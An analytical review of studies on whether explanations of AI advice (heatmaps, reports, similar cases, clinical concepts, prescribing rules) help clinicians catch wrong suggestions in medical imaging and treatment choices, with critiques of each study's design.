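Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 participants, mostly physicians, to rate eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays, as well as no explanation. The average ratings, from 1 to 5, included these:

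| | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

These preferences match the earlier ones, with heatmaps doing badly and text doing well. But across all formats, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses. Even with a box and a report, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

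Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, which seems to contradict the finding that people resist errors better with heatmaps than with prose. But Wagner and Schlippe showed only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each format, so a single difficult X-ray could account for the discrepancy. The examples also varied in quality. One report, printed beside a diagnosis of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), states that there is no acute disease, then describes a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), and never mentions atelectasis. A reader could reject that diagnosis from the explanation alone, which would not be possible with a fluent sentence written to fit the wrong answer.

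Developers have meanwhile made their models' prose much longer. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA model that goes through an X-ray region by region, as a radiologist might when thinking aloud. To create the training data, radiologists recorded their thoughts on 100 X-rays, and a language model then rewrote about 100,000 ordinary hospital reports in the same style. The researchers acknowledge that the rewriting could add some speculation.

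In a later training stage, Myronenko and colleagues rewarded the model for listing the right abnormalities in the right format and penalised it for writing too little. They added the penalty because the model otherwise learned to cut its reasoning short once the list was correct. They did not directly reward accurate reasoning at this stage. A long, systematic explanation may therefore reflect the length penalty as much as how the model found the abnormalities.

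Two radiologists tested the model on ten X-rays. They read each one without AI, then with a list of abnormalities, then with the full reasoning and a draft report. For abnormal X-rays, reading time fell from about 5.5 minutes without AI to 2.5 with the full reasoning. But by then the radiologists had already read the same X-ray twice, and they could paste in the draft. They reported that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions, and felt this more strongly when they saw the reasoning. Their reports are weak reassurance, because participants in *Fool Me Once?* also thought most highly of the explanation that led them to accept more errors. The NVIDIA test had no planned set of wrong suggestions to check whether the AI had biased the radiologists without their noticing.

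Some newer studies can't isolate an explanation's effect. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive care physicians read each X-ray without help and then again with AI heatmaps. Any change in their readings could come from the heatmap, the AI's advice or a second look.

Prose can also direct readers back to the X-ray. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 medical students and doctors judged whether 24 X-rays showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The AI's advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card with brief written cues, for example to look in the lower chest for a blunted angle between the ribs and the diaphragm. The card gave no diagnosis or heatmap. Its cues were instructions on what to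 check, unlike the sentences in *Fool Me Once?*, which gave evidence for the AI's finding.

When the AI was wrong, participants with access to the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often (8.5 times per case versus 6.0) and spent longer on the X-ray (5.1 seconds versus 4.3). They accepted wrong advice without any recorded check in 31.0% of cases, versus 37.5% in the other group. This last comparison is biased towards the card because opening it counted as a check.

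The card had a small effect on the final answers. Participants rejected 56.5% of wrong suggestions with the card (about 95 of 168) and 51.2% without it (about 86 of 168). Han and colleagues do not claim that the card improved diagnosis. More eye movement can also mean confusion. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study with radiologists, found that even ordinary computer-aided detection changes how they look at an X-ray.

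Some of the suggestions counted as wrong may have been correct. Han's team judged the advice against a public dataset's labels, which software had extracted from old radiology reports, and did not ask radiologists to confirm the labels. A repeat of the experiment with confirmed diagnoses could give one group the cue card and another a sentence like those in *Fool Me Once?*, to test whether the wording of a reason changes how many errors people catch.

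## Heatmaps, similar cases and clinical concepts across medical imaging

Each of the chest X-ray experiments tested a few kinds of explanation on a single task. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues compared kinds of explanation across medical imaging in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review published in May 2026. They conclude that heatmaps and other feature attributions improve clinicians' opinions of an AI system but rarely their diagnoses, while example-based and concept-based explanations show more promise. This would support explaining AI in clinical terms across medical imaging, but the evidence comes from only a few studies, most of them small.

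### Good ratings and few safety tests

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations from AI that reads medical images. They screened 5,687 records and kept 51 studies. Of these, 37 tested feature attributions, 11 tested example-based explanations and 6 tested concept-based ones. Some tested more than one kind.

The 51 studies had 861 participants in total. Ud Din and colleagues call them all clinicians, but the figure appears to include 118 non-experts from one study. The median study had ten participants, and 33 studies had ten or fewer. Only eight studies had a low risk of bias, partly because the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk.

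They then sorted the results by what each study had explicitly measured:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Safety here means whether an explanation keeps clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Only six of the 51 studies tested it explicitly, and only two of those had positive results.

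The high scores for understanding and trust mostly come from clinicians' self-reports. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six types of AI output and often understood them less well than they thought. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, another systematic review, found a positive association with trust in only four of seven imaging studies. Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, showed heatmaps to 26 medical experts, who found them reasonably relevant and understandable but gave neutral answers when asked whether they trusted the AI more.

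The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions also need careful interpretation because Ud Din and colleagues accepted comparisons with clinicians who had no AI help. An improvement in such a comparison may come entirely from the AI's diagnosis rather than the explanation.

### What a heatmap added for neurosurgeons

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, separated the two effects. They showed 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most still in training, 25 MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour. For each scan, the surgeons decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. They answered again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a third time after seeing a heatmap.

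The researchers compared 16 heatmap methods and chose the one most faithful to the model, so a poor choice of method is unlikely to explain a disappointing result.

| | Surgeon alone | With AI prediction | With prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Answers changed at this step | – | 44 | 13 |
| Changed from wrong to right | – | 36 | 9 |
| Changed from right to wrong | – | 8 | 4 |

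The prediction significantly improved accuracy, but the heatmap's additional 0.8 points could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.35). Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results for explanations. They also report that 31% of the changes prompted by the heatmap were wrong, but that was only 4 of 13 changes.

Since the surgeons answered before seeing the AI's prediction, the published counts also give RAIR and RSR. In 94 decisions, the surgeon was initially wrong and the AI was right. The surgeon switched in 36 of these, for a RAIR of 38%. In 50 decisions, the surgeon was initially right and the AI was wrong. The surgeon kept the right answer in 42 of these, for an RSR of 84%. After the surgeons saw the heatmap, RAIR was between 43% and 45% and RSR was between 80% and 86%. The exact values depend on how many of the 13 changes came from surgeons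 who had already changed their answer once.

The heatmap may therefore have led surgeons to accept correct advice slightly more often, with no clear effect on how they handled wrong advice. However, only three scans counted as AI errors, and the researchers question the official diagnosis for one of them. The surgeons had also committed to an answer twice before they saw the heatmap, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds again.

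The surgeons' comments help explain why the heatmap had so little effect. One wondered whether a highlighted area marked central necrosis, the dead tissue in the middle of a tumour. But the map had not highlighted other necrosis elsewhere, so the surgeon couldn't tell what the AI had detected. Like the dermatologist's map of a mole's lower left corner, the heatmap showed which area influenced the model but not why.

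In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), an earlier study of the same tumour-grading task, six neurosurgeons said they expected a heatmap to mark the features that distinguish one grade from another and to show which type of MRI image mattered. Jin and colleagues suggest combining the location with a written description of the feature. The melanoma model provides something close to this, though the surgeons did not test it.

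When asked before each heatmap whether they wanted to see it, 23 of the 35 surgeons said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans, and five never did. Surgeons were more likely to want the heatmap when the AI's prediction differed from their own judgment. Showing it only on request would save time, but surgeons who already agreed with a wrong prediction might never ask to see it.

### An emergency department and a breast cancer experiment

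Ud Din and colleagues cite an emergency department study as their main real-world evidence that heatmaps don't change decisions. They write that 45 physicians in the study used an AI tool with Grad-CAM heatmaps to read chest X-rays for Covid-19 pneumonia and did not change their diagnoses.

The original paper doesn't support this account. In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) asked physicians three questions: whether the tool was easy to use, whether it contributed to their decisions and, if so, how. The physicians answered for 202 X-rays and said the tool had contributed to their decisions for 41 (20%), including the treatment plan for 12 and the final diagnosis for 6. Several reported that the AI had led them to order coronavirus tests, some of which were positive.

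Nobody recorded what the physicians would have diagnosed without the tool, so the survey can't show whether their diagnoses changed. It can't show that the tool improved care either, since the physicians chose whether to respond and there was no comparison group.

The coloured map showed the AI's estimate of the probability of pneumonia-like changes at each point of the X-ray. It was therefore the AI's suggestion itself, not an explanation in the usual sense. Grad-CAM would have shown which areas had influenced a suggestion. The study is a useful early account of AI in a busy hospital, but it provides little evidence on whether explanations work.

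A breast cancer experiment provides better evidence against adding detail. In *The impact of AI explanations on clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians AI suggestions accompanied first by a confidence score, then by a map of the tumour's location, and then by a more detailed map with confidence information. According to Ud Din and colleagues, clinicians were less accurate with the added detail than with the simplest form of AI advice, and found the more detailed versions harder to understand. Their trust did not change significantly.

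The most detailed version added both location and confidence information, so the harm may have come from the amount of information. If so, clinical explanations could cause the same harm, because a tool that shows a trial summary, a guideline passage and a list of diagnostic criteria gives the clinician even more to read.

### Clinical concepts in prostate MRI and fetal ultrasound

Prostate MRI is where Ud Din and colleagues see the clearest contrast between heatmaps and clinical concepts. They compare three studies in which radiologists evaluated AI explanations:

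| Explanation | Radiologists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions (2022) | 10 | No improvement in finding lesions |
| Feature attributions (2024) | 10 | Low ratings for trust, understanding and usefulness |
| Interactive concept-based explanations (2023) | 7 | Better understanding, trust and scoring accuracy |

The concept-based study measured accuracy in terms of PI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to score how likely a lesion is to be a significant cancer. An explanation that uses the same signs as this scale could help a radiologist apply it. For instance, if the AI gives a high score because a lesion has a blurred edge, the radiologist can look at the edge and disagree.

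The contrast is suggestive, but the studies involved different AI systems, radiologists and designs. The radiologists who disliked the feature attributions complained mainly that they marked the wrong places, so more accurate maps might have done better, as the hand-drawn boxes did on chest X-rays. The same team ran both feature-attribution studies, so they aren't fully independent evidence. The successful study combined concepts with Grad-CAM, according to the review's list of methods. Its result may show that concepts are a useful addition to a heatmap rather than better than one.

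Researchers could settle this by showing the same radiologists the same AI predictions, once with a heatmap and once with named features. With only seven radiologists, chance would greatly affect the results of even a fair comparison.

The largest concept-based study in the review involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals and an AI system for fetal growth scans. These scans depend on capturing the right view of the fetus, so the system explained its assessments using anatomical landmarks and image quality. Clinicians judged the explanations useful in about 75% of cases. The study is stronger than most because it had a low risk of bias and took place in hospitals. But a clinician can find an explanation useful and still accept a wrong assessment because of it, as Kayser and colleagues found with written reasons for chest X-ray diagnoses.

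### Who took part in the safety tests

Together the six explicit safety tests had 86 participants:

| Explanation | Clinicians | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several formats, including SHAP | 10 | Clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although some of its predictions were deliberately wrong |
| Coloured heatmaps | 16 | No improvement |
| Increasingly detailed breast cancer explanations | 28 | Accuracy fell |
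| Clinical attributes and prototypes | 6 | Helped with right predictions, did harm with wrong ones |
| Similar cases | 16 | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |
| Evidence for and against a diagnosis | 10 | Accuracy and the match between trust and correctness improved |

Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who favour designs that make clinicians stop and think, ran both successful tests. Neither is among the eight studies with a low risk of bias. The similar-case display raised accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points, or about one extra correct diagnosis in 48.

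A 2024 study weakens the case for clinical concepts. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues showed six radiologists AI predictions with no explanation, with scores for clinically named features, or with those scores and typical example images, called prototypes. When the AI was right, the radiologists did better with fuller explanations. When it was wrong, the scores alone made little difference, but the scores and prototypes together made the radiologists less accurate.

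By Ud Din and colleagues' own definitions, feature scores are concept-based explanations and prototypes are example-based, yet they cite this result as a failure of feature-attribution methods. Classified by those definitions, the study would support a warning about the methods they prefer, similar to the one they give about heatmaps. This is only one study of six radiologists, but most of the positive evidence for concept-based explanations comes from samples that are hardly larger.

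A larger experiment, with more participants than all six safety tests combined, supports their doubts about heatmaps. When 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues describe the experiment but left it out of their 51 studies because people had designed its explanations by hand.

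### Why similar cases and opposing evidence might help

When an AI suggests glioblastoma, a heatmap explains only that choice to the surgeon. The screen could instead show two earlier scans that resemble the new patient's, one from a confirmed glioblastoma and one from a confirmed lower-grade glioma. The surgeon would then have to consider which scan is the better match and why. If the AI has mistaken a lower-grade glioma for a glioblastoma, the surgeon already has a case with the correct diagnosis to compare.

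A for-and-against display does the same with reasons. It might list the tumour's bright rim, which is common in glioblastomas, as a reason for that diagnosis, and the small amount of swelling around it as a reason against. Cabitza and colleagues call this design "judicial", because the clinician weighs two sides like a judge, and contrast it with an "oracular" system that gives only an answer. As with the paths in the maze example, the clinician sees more than one option and can check which is better supported.

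Active comparison is a plausible reason why similar cases and opposing evidence could raise RSR. It also fits the failure of the single comparison images in *Care to Explain?*, which always showed the disease that the AI had suggested. But Ud Din and colleagues infer active comparison from the results and report no direct measurement of it. Eye tracking could show whether clinicians look back and forth between the cases, and a display with two cases of the same diagnosis would be a good control.

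Opposing evidence may also lead clinicians to reject good advice. If an AI is right in 88% of cases, the evidence will usually favour its answer, and a display that gives equal space to both sides may obscure this. In the neurosurgery study, raising RSR from 84% to 94% would have saved five right answers. But a fall in RAIR from 38% to 33% would have cancelled the gain, because surgeons had almost twice as many chances to benefit from the AI as to be misled by it. The display would still be worthwhile if mistakes caused by the AI were more serious than those the AI could have prevented.

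### Altered images and the boundaries between methods

Ud Din and colleagues regard a study of 118 non-experts as the strongest evidence for example-based explanations. Researchers randomly assigned the participants to one of three types of explanation for a medical image classifier. One group saw counterfactual images, which software had altered just enough to reverse the AI's diagnosis. The other two groups saw image areas highlighted by either LIME, which changes parts of an image to test how the prediction changes, or LRP, which traces the prediction back through the network's layers.

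The counterfactual images did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The researchers had calculated beforehand how many participants they needed, which Ud Din and colleagues describe as rare in this field. But the participants were not clinicians, so the result may not apply to people with medical training. A lay person can be satisfied by seeing that the altered image has a lighter patch than the original, while a radiologist may notice that the patch doesn't look like any known disease, or may already know what the counterfactual is meant to teach.

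The review's 51 studies also omit some of the most relevant evidence, the two melanoma experiments that explained AI diagnoses with dermatologists' criteria, perhaps because the search required a term for surveys or questionnaires. The first experiment had 116 clinicians, more than any clinician sample in the review, and its concept-based explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Accuracy did improve in the second, although Chanda and colleagues report that 20 of its 76 dermatologists did worse with explanations and 22 did no better. Including both would have made the review's evidence on concepts much more extensive and less uniformly positive.

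A success for concepts or examples does not necessarily count against model-internal explanations either, because many of these methods also rely on the model's internal calculations. One example is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which the successful prostate study used. Developers collect images with and without a feature, such as a blurred edge, and find the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two sets. They then calculate whether moving the numbers for a patient's image slightly in that direction would raise the cancer score. If it would, the blurred edge counted towards the diagnosis. The result is in a radiologist's terms, but it comes from the same network as a heatmap would.

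Example-based methods vary in the same way. A counterfactual image shows what would change the model's prediction, and some prototype models diagnose by comparing parts of the new image with learned examples. A similar patient from a hospital archive can provide evidence independent of the AI, because a biopsy may have confirmed that patient's diagnosis. However, the AI's measure of similarity may still determine which patients the clinician sees.

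Ud Din and colleagues list 33 explanation methods in all, and none of them shows clinicians a trial report or a guideline.

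## Treatment choices explained by feature weights, colleagues' decisions and trial results

Researchers could score most answers in the imaging studies as right or wrong because a biopsy or a panel of specialists had settled the diagnosis. Treatment choices are harder to score because two good doctors may give the same patient different doses, and nobody learns what the other dose would have done. Experiments on drug doses in intensive care, antidepressants and treatment for a blood cancer have therefore had to measure something other than plain accuracy.

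### Influence and error without a right answer

One solution is to measure how far the advice moves a decision. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, use a formula from research on how people take advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (suggested dose − first dose)

If a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI suggests 300 and the doctor settles on 200, the AI's influence is the doctor's change divided by the initial gap, or 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5. A doctor who ignores the suggestion scores 0 and one who adopts it scores 1. When doctors don't give a first answer, researchers can show the same patient to different doctors, some with the AI's advice and some without, and compare the doses they choose.

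Neither method shows whether the change was good for the patient. An influence of 0.5 is harmful if 300 ml an hour would overload the patient's heart, and too low if the patient needs the full 300 ml an hour. To study errors, researchers can invent advice that almost any specialist would call dangerous, or have experts grade the treatment options in advance. Researchers can use the grades to score decisions, but a clinician who disagrees with the experts counts as wrong even if the treatment would have worked.

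Researchers can also show clinicians two pieces of evidence that favour different treatments and record which one they follow. This measures how much each piece influences their decisions, but not how much it should.

### Sepsis doses with colleagues' prescriptions or an AI suggestion

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure may fall too low to supply the organs. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Serious errors in either dose can be fatal, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient.

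Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested suggestions from the AI Clinician, a system that learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients with sepsis. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of both treatments for the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor saw 12 patients, some with each of these screens:

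- the patient's data alone
- the data and a plot of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data and the AI's suggested doses
- the data, the AI's suggested doses and a list of five important features.

The researchers then compared the doses for each patient with those chosen by doctors who had seen only the data:

| Added to the patient's data | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
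|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 (*P* = 0.87) | 0.04 (*P* = 0.20) |
| AI suggestion | 90 (*P* = 0.002) | 0.05 (*P* = 0.010) |
| AI suggestion and features | 85 (*P* = 0.007) | 0.05 (*P* = 0.002) |

The AI's suggestion significantly changed what doctors prescribed, but adding the list of features did not significantly increase that effect. The bare suggestion may already have persuaded every doctor open to persuasion, or the explanation may have been too basic to add anything.

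The way the software made the list supports the second possibility. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests doses for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. It could help explain why the patient belonged to the group, but not why that group should receive more vasopressor. A normal sodium level could top the list simply because most of the group had one. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible as reasons.

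The plot of colleagues' doses had no significant effect, but this doesn't mean doctors trust an AI more than each other. The plot showed usual practice, which was probably close to what many participants already had in mind, whereas the AI sometimes suggested a quite different dose. The AI also gave a single number, while the plot gave a range.

Colleagues' decisions are a form of clinical evidence, but the experiment showed them instead of the AI's suggestion. The doctors seemed to like the idea of seeing both together. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated its usefulness at 3.0 and consultants at 2.4, compared with 2.2 and 2.0 for the feature explanations. The experiment didn't test the combination, but it might protect against extreme advice, because a doctor who sees that the AI's dose is twice what colleagues gave has a reason to look again.

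### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

To test how physicians respond to bad AI advice, Festor and colleagues put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients, chose doses, saw an AI suggestion with several explanations and chose again. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made two of the six dangerous, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

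Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe suggestions and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for the unsafe suggestions includes cases where the physician asked for a senior opinion.

These physicians resisted bad advice far better than the physicians in *Care to Explain?*, who misdiagnosed about three quarters of the X-rays that came with wrong advice. They had three advantages: they had committed to a dose before they saw the AI's, the unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet evaluated the tool prospectively. That warning may also have made them wary of the safe suggestions.

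The explanations appeared with every suggestion, so their effect is unknown. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed eye-tracking data from 19 physicians in the simulated ward. The physicians' eyes stopped on the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times versus 704), mainly because they looked more at the suggestion itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 stops with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to be reliable with so few physicians. The physicians did not look at the monitor or chart more often either. They may have recognised the dangerous doses from what they already knew.

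In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. This succeeded only 5% of the time. A senior colleague might have been more persuasive, but the result suggests that physicians who have committed to a dose are hard to dissuade with words alone.

### Prescribing rules for antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, ran one of the few experiments that both compared a clinical explanation with one in the style of a model-internal explanation and included wrong advice.

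They asked 220 US clinicians, 89% of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five experts had graded 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). Each clinician answered five cases without AI help and 12 with a suggestion, of which eight were best choices and four were worst choices. The clinicians saw the suggestions with one of the following:

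- no explanation
- a placebo, which said only that the suggestion was based on the patient's diagnostic codes
- four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction
- prescribing rules written by two specialists, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

The rules are the domain-specific explanation. They included reasons to avoid a drug as well as reasons to choose it, so they could in principle help clinicians spot bad advice. One of the wrong suggestions was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. A clinician who read a rule against giving venlafaxine to such patients would have good reason to reject the suggestion.

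Without AI help, clinicians scored an average of 0.357. Their scores with AI help were:

| Explanation | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations protected clinicians from the wrong suggestions. Average scores stayed below 0.357 with every explanation, though the drop was statistically significant only with features. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that features may have done worst because they gave clinicians less information than the rules did.

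The ranking favours clinical reasons, but it is weak evidence for them. The features did significantly worse than no AI help, but that doesn't mean they did significantly worse than the bare suggestion or the rules. The placebo contained almost no information, yet the score for right suggestions was 0.037 lower with it than with no explanation, which gives an idea of how much the scores vary by chance. For wrong suggestions, the rules raised the score by 0.029 compared with no explanation, and the features lowered it by 0.036. Both changes are smaller than the placebo's apparent effect.

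Overall, the explanations made little practical difference. Since two thirds of the suggestions were right, the average score was about 0.36 with no explanation, 0.35 with features and 0.37 with rules. Always taking the AI's top suggestion would have scored 0.67.

Clinicians therefore lost far more points by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. One reason may be that the researchers presented each suggestion as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how often the AI was right. The clinicians may also have had defensible reasons to disagree with the experts. Most were psychiatrists, and half had prescribed antidepressants for at least ten years, yet on average they scored lower than someone who always picked a fair choice would have. All five experts came from the north-eastern United States, so their grades may partly reflect local habits.

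### When a trial and a model disagree about myeloma

A prescribing rule gives the clinician a reason but not the evidence behind it. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, instead showed physicians the results of a randomised trial, which could contradict the AI. The GPT-3 literature prototype was also meant to show contrary evidence.

The experiment concerned multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in the bone marrow. According to registry studies that Hussain and colleagues cite, about 40% of myeloma patients would not have qualified for the trials that supported their treatments. A machine learning model trained on a wider range of patients could help to fill this gap in the evidence.

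Thirty-two physicians chose between two unnamed treatments, "red" and "blue", for 12 versions of a 62-year-old man. The versions differed in general fitness, kidney disease, lung disease and genetic risk. The physicians first saw a simulated trial in which patients on red survived longer without their cancer progressing, with similar side effects on both treatments. A banner showed whether the patient would have qualified for the trial. The physicians chose a treatment, then saw a simulated model's predictions for the patient and chose again. They learned only afterward how well the model had performed and whether its training data included similar patients.

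These are the results for seven of the versions:

| Patient qualifies for the trial | Similar patients in the model's training data | Model's prediction | Switched treatment after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Agrees with the trial | 0 of 32 |
| Yes | Yes | Red is better for survival but has worse side effects | 9 of 32 |
| Yes | Yes | No survival benefit from red | 21 of 32 |
| Yes | Yes | No survival benefit from red, worse side effects | 28 of 32 |
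| No | Yes | No survival benefit from red | 18 of 32 |
| No | Yes | No survival benefit from red, worse side effects | 23 of 32 |
| No | No | No survival benefit from red | 23 of 32 |

When the model contradicted the trial about survival, most physicians in these versions switched to blue, even when the patient qualified for the trial and the physicians did not yet know anything about the model's quality. For patients who did not qualify, more physicians had already chosen blue, so fewer could switch.

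Hussain and colleagues interpret the switching as a sign of automation bias. It may be, but a trial result and a model's prediction can differ without either being wrong. Suppose red gives 80% of patients an extra 12 months and does nothing for the 20% with high-risk genetics. The average gain in the trial would be 9.6 months, while an accurate model would predict no gain for a high-risk patient. The physicians who saw no survival benefit from red were in fact looking at a high-risk patient, so trusting the model could have been right. But they had no reason to think that this model was accurate.

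A simulation like this has no correct treatment, so neither accuracy nor RSR can be calculated. Most physicians in the experiment followed a model they knew nothing about, even with a trial's results on the screen. The experiment can't show whether those results made them less likely to follow the model, because no physician saw its predictions without the trial results.

Partly to shorten the study, Hussain and colleagues left out patients who qualified for the trial but differed from the model's training data. These patients would have provided the most useful test of restraint, because the trial would clearly have been the better guide for them and a switch to blue would have been much easier to call a mistake.

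The screen may also have encouraged switching. It labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level", which made the model sound more relevant to the patient. The trial results always came first, so physicians may have taken the request for a second answer as a hint to reconsider. Of the 32 physicians, 29 were still in training and half were not cancer specialists. An experienced oncologist would know the real trials and could consult colleagues or guidelines. Some newer cancer tools link their advice to such guidelines.

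### What physicians did with information about the model

Learning about the model's quality affected physicians' confidence more consistently than their treatment choices. Physicians generally became more confident and rated the model as more reliable when they learned that the training data included similar patients, and both ratings fell when they learned that it did not. But for the patient in the last row of the table, only 3 of the 32 physicians changed their treatment choice on learning that the training data included no similar patients.

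Sticking with blue was not clearly unreasonable in that case, because the patient would not have qualified for the trial either. Physicians also received mixed information, because they saw the model's good results on outside data together with the warning about its training data. Of the six participants interviewed, two took the good results as a reason not to worry about the warning. Another found the warning reassuring because they saw it as honest, which suggests that a disclosure meant to lower trust can raise it.

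For three of the patients, the physicians also learned whether the model reproduced a trial's result when applied to ordinary medical records of people who resembled the trial's participants. If it does, there is more reason to trust its predictions for people whom the trial left out. Physicians became more confident when the model passed this check and less confident when it failed, but the changes were significant for only one patient.

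This response was sensible, but 20 of the 32 physicians could not correctly explain the check afterwards. They may have reacted to the words "successful" and "failed" without knowing what had succeeded or failed, in which case they would respond the same way to a worthless check.

Physicians' comments also differed from what most of them did. One wrote that when the trial and the model disagreed, the model's data was "easy to throw out". In the interviews, physicians tended to return to the trial's treatment after hearing that the model's data lacked similar patients, but hardly anyone did so in the survey. Hussain and colleagues suspect that the interviewer's presence caused this difference.

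### Stated value and measured effect

A 2026 study asked clinicians which explanations they value. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians five patients whom a model had identified as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each patient came with three model-internal explanations:

- a feature attribution for the patient's measurements at each point in time
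- a counterfactual with altered measurements and a lower predicted risk
- a rule, which listed conditions that were enough to produce the prediction, such as a breathing rate above 20 together with a heart rate above 92.

Such a rule describes the model, unlike the prescribing rules in the antidepressant experiment, which describe good practice.

| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
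| Increased trust in the model (−2 to +2) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model (−2 to +2) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Changes to the clinician's ranking of features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Positive written comments | 15 of 24 | 4 of 23 | 5 of 25 |

Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize feature attributions. The clinicians clearly liked them best, but most of the results in the table are opinions. The exception is the ranking, in which clinicians listed the five features they thought best indicated the patient's risk and could revise the list after each explanation. An attribution already scores the features by importance, so it is the easiest of the three explanations to turn into a ranking. A changed ranking is also not necessarily a better one, and clinicians made no treatment decisions that could have revealed an improvement. The study had no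 deliberately wrong predictions and no clinical explanation for comparison.

Attributions may appeal to clinicians partly because they look familiar. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many of the cardiovascular clinicians felt the SHAP explanations matched their own experience, and one said they would have guessed the same top feature. As with the dermatologists' criteria, such agreement can reassure clinicians even when they and the model make the same mistake.

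In studies that measured both, clinicians' opinions often did not match their treatment decisions. The intensive care doctors who rated the feature explanations as more useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who knew more about machine learning rated the suggestions as more helpful but followed them less. Those extremely familiar with it chose the suggested drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not familiar at all. Clinicians also found wrong suggestions about equally helpful with every explanation. They rated the features slightly higher (3.48 out of 5) than the prescribing rules (3.36), although they made worse choices with the features.

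*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* found that trust, satisfaction and usability ratings all correlated with acceptance of the AI's advice on blood products. Such ratings may therefore help to predict whether clinicians will accept advice, but not whether accepting it is appropriate.

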